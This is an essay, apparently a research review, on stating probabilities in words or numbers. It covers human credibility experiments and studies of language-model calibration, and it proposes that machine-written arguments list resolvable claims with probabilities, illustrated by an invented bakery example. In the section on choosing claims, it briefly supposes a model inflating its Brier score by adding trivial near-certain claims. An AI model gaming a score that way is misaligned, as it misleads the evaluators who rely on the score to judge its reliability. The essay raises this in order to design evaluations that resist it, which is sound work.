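Judging probabilities in words instead of numbers doesn't seem to make people's judgments much worse. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993), in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, had people do both. Each person chose a small set of words and gave them numerical meanings. The accuracy scores were almost identical, although people were somewhat more overconfident in words. The scorer knew what each person meant by each word, but readers of an ordinary report don't. A writer who dislikes numbers could therefore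 draft in words and add the numbers afterwards.

### Credibility after a forecast fails

In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that when an improbable event occurred, readers thought a forecaster who had given a number was more credible than one who had written "unlikely". This was true of ranges as well as single figures. Forecasters may still fear that a number will embarrass them if the event happens, because "unlikely" seems to leave more room for excuses than "a 20% chance".

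Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, suspected that this was only part of the pattern, because all those forecasts had turned out badly. They asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser described a substantial rise as "unlikely", "likely", "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants imagined investing after a high forecast or staying out after a low one, then learned whether the stock had gone up or down. They rated how accurate the adviser was, how much credit or blame he or she deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. A second experiment, with 601 people and chances of 25% and 75%, gave the same results.

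| Forecast of a rise | Stock rises | Stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| Low ("unlikely", or 20% to 25%) | Number more credible | Word more credible |
| High ("likely", or 70% to 75%) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Using words instead of numbers did not protect the adviser when the forecast failed. It made matters worse for the adviser when a low forecast was followed by a rise, and made no difference when a high forecast was followed by a fall. These experiments do not support avoiding numbers for fear of blame.

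Collins and Mandel attribute the results to the direction of the wording. "Unlikely to rise" draws attention to the stock's failure to rise and sounds like advice not to buy, which is bad advice if the stock then rises and good advice if it falls. "A 20% chance of rising" presents the rise as possible, so the recommendation is less clear and the adviser gets less blame or credit. "Likely" and "70%" both sound like advice to buy, which would explain why the format made no difference to high forecasts.

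The second experiment also showed that readers did not judge the adviser by the probability they had inferred. They took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average, yet they judged the adviser harshly when the event happened, even though a 48% forecast is hardly wrong in that case. Once Collins and Mandel controlled for whether the implied advice had turned out well, the forecast's numerical error was no longer related to the adviser's credibility.

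A well-calibrated adviser who gives stocks a 20% chance of rising will see four out of five fail to rise. In such cases, participants found advisers more credible when they used words instead of numbers. An adviser who cared only about reputation might therefore choose "unlikely" for improbable events, at least with clients who judge each forecast separately. Participants in these experiments saw a single forecast, so the results can't show how clients would treat an adviser with a long record of numbers that they could check.

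Collins and Mandel recommend that experts give the forecast as a number and argue for their advice separately. A financial adviser could write, "The stock has about a 20% chance of rising substantially. I would not buy it, because you would probably lose money that you need next year." A scorer can then use the 20%, and the client can question the advice without guessing the odds from it.

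## Asking language models for numbers in the arguments they write

An organization that wants numbers from human analysts has to overcome their reluctance to give them. A language model will usually state a number when asked for one, so it would be easy to require numbers in machine-written arguments. Scorers would then not have to translate the model's probability words into numbers, but readers would benefit only if the numbers were informative.

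### What the model would have to write

Under such a rule, the prompt would ask the model to add a list of claims to its argument:

1. List the claims on which the argument depends, and word each one so that a reader can understand it on its own.
2. Label each claim as a premise, an inference or the conclusion. An inference has the form "if this premise is true, the conclusion is true".
3. Make each claim resolvable, usually by adding a date and a measurable threshold. If that is impossible, say so and leave the claim without a number.
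4. Give each resolvable claim a single probability. For an inference, this is the probability of the conclusion if the premise is true.
5. Check that the conclusion's probability is consistent with the others.

The fourth step is to ask for a single probability, because Thaler, Toma and Wang found that people who want to persuade choose ranges about as readily as words.

Researchers already use parts of this procedure. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to break long factual answers into separate claims and state a confidence for each. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) gives a model a situation and a possible effect and asks how likely the effect is, on a scale from 0 to 100. A scorer could ask for the probability of an inference in the same way.

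### A paragraph before and after

Take this invented paragraph from a model's report on a town's shops:

> The bakery on Mill Street will probably close by next summer. Its rent is likely to go up when the lease ends, and the owner might not be able to afford that. The new supermarket has possibly taken some of its customers, and the owner seems to have lost heart.

The model's list might look like this:

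| Original wording | Role | Claim that judges could check | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "likely to go up" | Premise | The landlord will ask for at least 10% more rent in the new lease | 80% |
| "might not be able to afford that" | Inference | If the landlord asks for at least 10% more, the bakery will close by 31 August 2027 | 65% |
| "possibly taken some of its customers" | Premise | The bakery's sales were lower in the year after the supermarket opened than in the year before | 60% |
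| "seems to have lost heart" | Premise | None | None |
| "will probably close" | Conclusion | The bakery will close by 31 August 2027 | 70% |

These numbers reveal a problem that the words concealed. If *x* is the probability that the bakery closes without such a rent increase, then

$$P(\text{closes}) = 0.65 \times 0.80 + x \times 0.20$$

For the answer to be 70%, *x* would have to be 90%. The bakery would then be more likely to close without the increase than with it, which contradicts the argument. If *x* is 25%, the conclusion has a probability of 57%. The model should add *x* to its list and lower the conclusion, perhaps to a rounded 55%:

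> The bakery on Mill Street has about a 55% chance of closing by 31 August 2027. There is about an 80% chance that the landlord will ask for at least 10% more rent, and if so, about a 65% chance that it will close by that date. There is about a 60% chance that the bakery's sales have fallen since the supermarket opened. The owner seems to have lost heart.

A scorer can now check the claims about the rent, the sales and the closure, but can score the inference only if the landlord asks for the higher rent. The claim about sales is narrower than the original, because sales could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the supermarket. A scorer still can't score the claims about the owner's state of mind or about whether the rent caused the closure.

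Precise wording is hard even in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of settling each one. Five lacked a clear true-or-false question that matched the original problem. In one of them, the wording allowed a constant to be zero, which left the equation with no real condition to satisfy, and the model's answer relied on this.

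A model that picks its own claims can also improve its score by adding easy ones. If it adds twelve obvious truths at 99% to four claims with an average Brier score of 0.25, the average falls to 0.06. A person or a different model should therefore choose the claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate model to extract claims of at most 15 words each, although that model would need instructions to skip trivial ones.

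### How accurate the stated numbers are

Researchers began asking models for percentages in about 2022, and the early studies generally found that stated confidence was much higher than accuracy. The best recent models do much better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four possible answers each. A model that guessed every time and stated 25% would average a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), who had a minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

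When the models could not know the answer to a question with four choices, they often gave a probability of 25%, which is the chance that a random guess is right. Claims in an argument have no such obvious number to fall back on.

Language models' calibration depends on the difficulty of the question, which an average doesn't show. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. On one set of questions, a model guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that its guess was within a certain number of years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from US life tables. The models were much too confident when the guess had to be within one year and not confident enough when it had to be within 20.

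Easy questions can make newer models look well calibrated too. In the company preprint *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models to read values off charts. The table compares some of these results with those for the conjectures.

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Right or successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at death, within 1 year (Michael and colleagues) | 11 models | 34% | 10% |
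| Age at death, within 20 years (Michael and colleagues) | 11 models | 81% | 92% |
| Reading charts (Sánchez) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Reading charts (Sánchez) | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Reading charts (Sánchez) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Settling open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The last row covers the 87 conjectures that were clearly worded and still open when the model gave its numbers. The model settled nine of them in about three weeks. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a forecaster who gave 10% to every conjecture would have scored 0.093. Although the percentages were badly wrong, a mathematician could still use their ranking to decide which conjectures to try, because the model settled 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70.

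The model probably looked overconfident partly because it had listed only the conjectures it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. When estimates contain random errors, the highest ones are more likely to be too high, so a list chosen this way will look overconfident even if the estimates are right on average. Models that write arguments probably select claims similarly, by including those they rate as convincing. A scorer can test for this by also asking for probabilities on claims somebody else chose, including some that count against the conclusion.

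Letting a model reason before it answers seems to improve its calibration. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the calibration error on the age questions averaged 0.037 for models marketed as reasoning models and 0.150 for the others.

### Round numbers and the wording of the prompt

Models use few of the numbers available to them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 stated 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

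Gemini was right on 78% of all the questions, so a rating of "100" did little to identify its better answers. Dai and Wang also report that its numbers scored 0.79 on the ranking measure. That score is hard to reconcile with the other figures, which would allow at most about 0.57 if all the questions were pooled. Averaging over three question sets may explain some of the difference.

If a model gives 95% as its confidence in almost every answer, the number works much like the phrase "almost certain". A scorer can still measure overconfidence, though. If only 85% of the answers given 95% are right, the model is overconfident by ten points on them.

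Every model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, although GPT-5.2 improved only slightly. Each step on the shorter scale represents five percentage points, which is precise enough for most arguments.

The situation described in the prompt can also change the numbers. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models, mostly small ones, the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary settings. In one, the model played an employee trying to impress the boss, and in another, a suspect trying to convince an interrogator. The calibration of both the words and the numbers varied drastically between settings. Across all their tests, calibration errors reached 0.44.

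This is a particular concern for arguments, because a prompt that tells a model to argue for a conclusion also gives it a role. A scorer could ask for the probabilities again in a separate conversation that presents the claims without assigning a side. If the new probabilities differ widely from those in the argument, the role has probably influenced the ones in the argument.

### Whether the number matches the model's other behaviour

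A person's stated probability is sincere if they believe it, but researchers judge a model's by whether it agrees with other signs of confidence, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If the stated confidence is 95% but the model gives that answer only 12 times out of 20, the number overstates how settled the answer is.

The evidence suggests that the confidence models express is often a weak match for their consistency or accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the best models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a measure of how well the confidence of their wording matches the consistency of their answers, where 1 is a perfect match. For numerical confidence, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which simple classifiers using a model's internal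 activity could partly separate right answers from wrong ones, while the model's stated confidence did little better than chance. The internal activity therefore contains some information about the model's accuracy that the stated number leaves out.

Consistency isn't a perfect standard either, because a model can make the same mistake 20 times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared consistency with stated confidence on 50 hard science questions, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Consistency correlated slightly more strongly with being right (0.31, versus 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to discard. With so few questions, neither difference is reliable. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model gave a usable confidence number for only three.

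Asking a model to restate its confidence in an answer is a weaker test than asking it the question again, because a model that always states 95% would pass perfectly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that a model's confidence in a fixed answer usually changed little when the model reassessed it.

Stated numbers can also contradict each other. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Freedman and Toni, who found that models could not state probabilities that obeyed the basic rules of probability. One such rule is that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. For the bakery, a scorer could ask in separate conversations for the probability that it will close by the deadline and the probability that it will still be open. If the answers are 55% and 65%, the scorer knows before the deadline that at least one of them is wrong.

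### Words and numbers from the same model

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared the two formats. They asked models short factual questions, once telling them to hedge when uncertain and once asking for a numerical confidence. A small program trained on human ratings turned the hedges into numbers. The table shows four of the ten models they tested on SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions.

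| Model | Calibration error, hedges | Calibration error, numbers | Ranking measure, hedges | Ranking measure, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Hedges had lower calibration error than numbers for seven of the ten models. On the ranking measure, each format scored higher for five models, though GPT-5 mini's two scores were almost identical. Without the instruction to hedge, the models' wording was generally much less informative, so a fair comparison requires prompts that request hedges as explicitly as numbers.

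Two features of the method favour hedges. When calculating the calibration error, Tao and colleagues left out questions that a model declined to answer. An instruction to hedge may lead a model to decline more of the hard questions, which would reduce the error without making the remaining hedges better. The researchers also discarded human ratings far from the average, and the program then gave each hedge a value close to the average rating, so the hedges' scores don't reflect the disagreement among readers.

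A model's own use of a hedge varies too. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* measured how consistent a model's answers were when it used a given hedge, then tested whether that average held for other questions. GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from a different set. A scorer therefore couldn't safely take a value for GPT-5's "probably" from one subject and apply it to another.

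The strongest result against numbers comes from a small model. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B stories in which, for example, a pencil was in one of three boxes and the text ruled out only one. Asked whether the pencil was in a particular remaining box, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

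Only a rating of 5 counted as certain, and the rating was for confidence "about the answer to the yes/no question". A 5 could therefore mean certainty that the story didn't settle the matter, so the 80% may partly reflect an unclear question. Asking for the probability that the pencil is in the blue box would avoid this ambiguity, and a scorer could compare the answer with 50%.

### From short answers to arguments

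Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. A brief search of recent preprints found no experiment comparing arguments in which models had to put numbers on their claims with arguments hedged in words. The case for requiring numbers in arguments therefore rests partly on extrapolation.

The closest work uses models to argue for and against a statement. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025), a model writes one supporting and one attacking argument, does the same for each of those arguments, and assigns a strength to each of the six arguments and to the original statement. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for obtaining such strengths as a single percentage, which covers both how well the argument supports the statement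 and whether the argument itself is true.

That percentage can't meet the requirement, because it combines a premise with an inference. An argument whose premise is certainly true but barely relevant could receive the same 40% as one whose premise is doubtful but would be decisive if true. In either case, no later event shows whether 40% was right. The prompt also includes an instruction to "err on the side of caution" with moderate probabilities, which would distort a calibration score.

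Questions that need several linked steps give some idea of what happens in longer reasoning. Sánchez had models answer 41 invented finance questions by searching a folder of mostly irrelevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 100% on questions that needed two linked look-ups to 67% on those that needed five, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 92% to 38%. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The figures for five look-ups come from only seven questions, each asked three times, and an audit found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the grading program treated answers. The fall in accuracy is still worrying for arguments, where an early mistake can undermine everything that follows.

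A scorer also can't get the conclusion's probability by simply combining the scores of individual claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration* summarizes a response by the average or the lowest score of its claims, which may suit a list of separate facts. In the bakery argument, the average of the rent premise and the inference is 72.5% and the lower is 65%, but the conclusion's probability is only 57%.

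*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) handles uncertain premises more carefully. For every combination of premises that a reasoner could keep, it measures how well the conclusion follows and weights each result by the probability of that combination. Ten premises have 1,024 combinations. The combined result measures how well the conclusion is supported, which is different from its probability. For example, dropping the rent premise leaves the rent unknown, but the bakery calculation needs the chance of closure if the rent does not rise by 10%.

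A direct test would give the same model the same questions and ask for arguments that express probabilities in words, in numbers, or in both. Researchers would need to score the resolvable claims and check whether the instructions changed which claims the model made, because a model that avoided bold or interesting claims would get a better score but write a worse argument. Duan and colleagues found that asking models to include hedges did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on school mathematics, but they did not test numbers in longer arguments.

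### What readers do with a model's number

Readers have little to rely on besides a model's stated confidence. Ulmer and colleagues cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who showed that people have trouble recognizing a model's wrong answers. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on a model to how confident it appeared, and reliable expressions of uncertainty made them more accurate. A badly calibrated number can therefore do more damage than its effect on a score suggests. Judging by Dai and Wang's results, if a reader doesn't check answers when Gemini 3.1 Pro states a confidence of 100, about one in five of those answers will be wrong.

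Ulmer and colleagues also worry that readers will take a model's percentage as more authoritative than it is. People tend to treat round numbers as approximate and others as exact, so "57%" suggests a calculation and "about 55%" an estimate. Readers may also understand "I am 55% certain" differently from "there is a 55% chance". In a human study they describe, participants found the impersonal form more trustworthy and the personal form more agreeable. In a machine-written argument, "about a 55% chance" with the model's record on similar claims would be more useful than either form alone.

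Such a record requires numbers. The reader of the bakery report could learn from it that claims this model rates at 50% to 60% come true 40% of the time, and lower the estimate. This adjustment is less reliable when the new claim differs in kind from the old ones, because a model can be accurate about charts and badly overconfident about conjectures.

### Whether to require numbers

The main benefit of asking for numbers is that researchers can measure how far off a model was. Khaitan and colleagues could do this in the mathematics study because GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave numbers for its 87 conjectures. If it had called them "promising" instead, settling nine of them would not have contradicted it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models replied with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" in 54 cases, and the researchers left those replies out because they had no rule for scoring them.

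Adding a probability to "the owner has lost heart" doesn't make it possible to judge the claim true or false. A model's probabilities can also be well calibrated without depending on its argument, for instance if they are based on how often small bakeries close, so a grader would still have to read the reasoning.

The most serious objection to asking for numbers is that they may be poorly calibrated and readers may believe them. This justifies keeping untested numbers from readers who would act on them directly, but going back to words would leave the overconfidence in place and make it harder to detect. The case for words is stronger when a model hedges more accurately than it states numbers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on SimpleQA. Even then, a scorer needs a rule for converting the hedges into numbers, and the values may not apply to another subject.

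### Where to put the numbers

Numbers alone are the simplest format to score. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment with human readers, they communicated the intended range about as well as a word and range together. But a paragraph with a percentage in every clause is tiring to read and makes minor premises as prominent as the conclusion.

The combined format keeps the prose natural, but the word and the number can contradict each other if the model chooses them separately. The prompt in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* reduces this risk by giving the model a scale on which, for example, "likely" covers 66 to 84. The model should still write its own estimate, as in "likely (about 70%)", rather than the range from the scale.

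A third option is to write the argument in words and put the numbers in a machine-readable annex, with one entry for each claim. Each entry would hold the original sentence, the resolvable version, the claim's role, its probability and the date when judges can settle it. A program could then score thousands of arguments without interpreting hedges. But most people ignore a separate table of probabilities, so they would still read the hedges in their own way. A claim could be "almost certain" in the text and 70% in the annex, and the model would be scored on a number that most readers hadn't seen.

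A program could prevent such mismatches by choosing each word from the number in the annex. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does something similar. It starts from a measured confidence, picks a phrase using the human averages that Vogel and colleagues compiled, and works the phrase into the answer or adds it at the end. This makes the wording consistent, but individual readers will still disagree about what the phrase means.

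The annex works best if the most important numbers also appear in the text. In the bakery report, a shopkeeper deciding whether to take over the premises needs to see the 55% chance of closure and the 80% chance of a higher rent. The annex can hold the rest, including the 25% chance that the bakery will close even if the rent does not rise by 10%.
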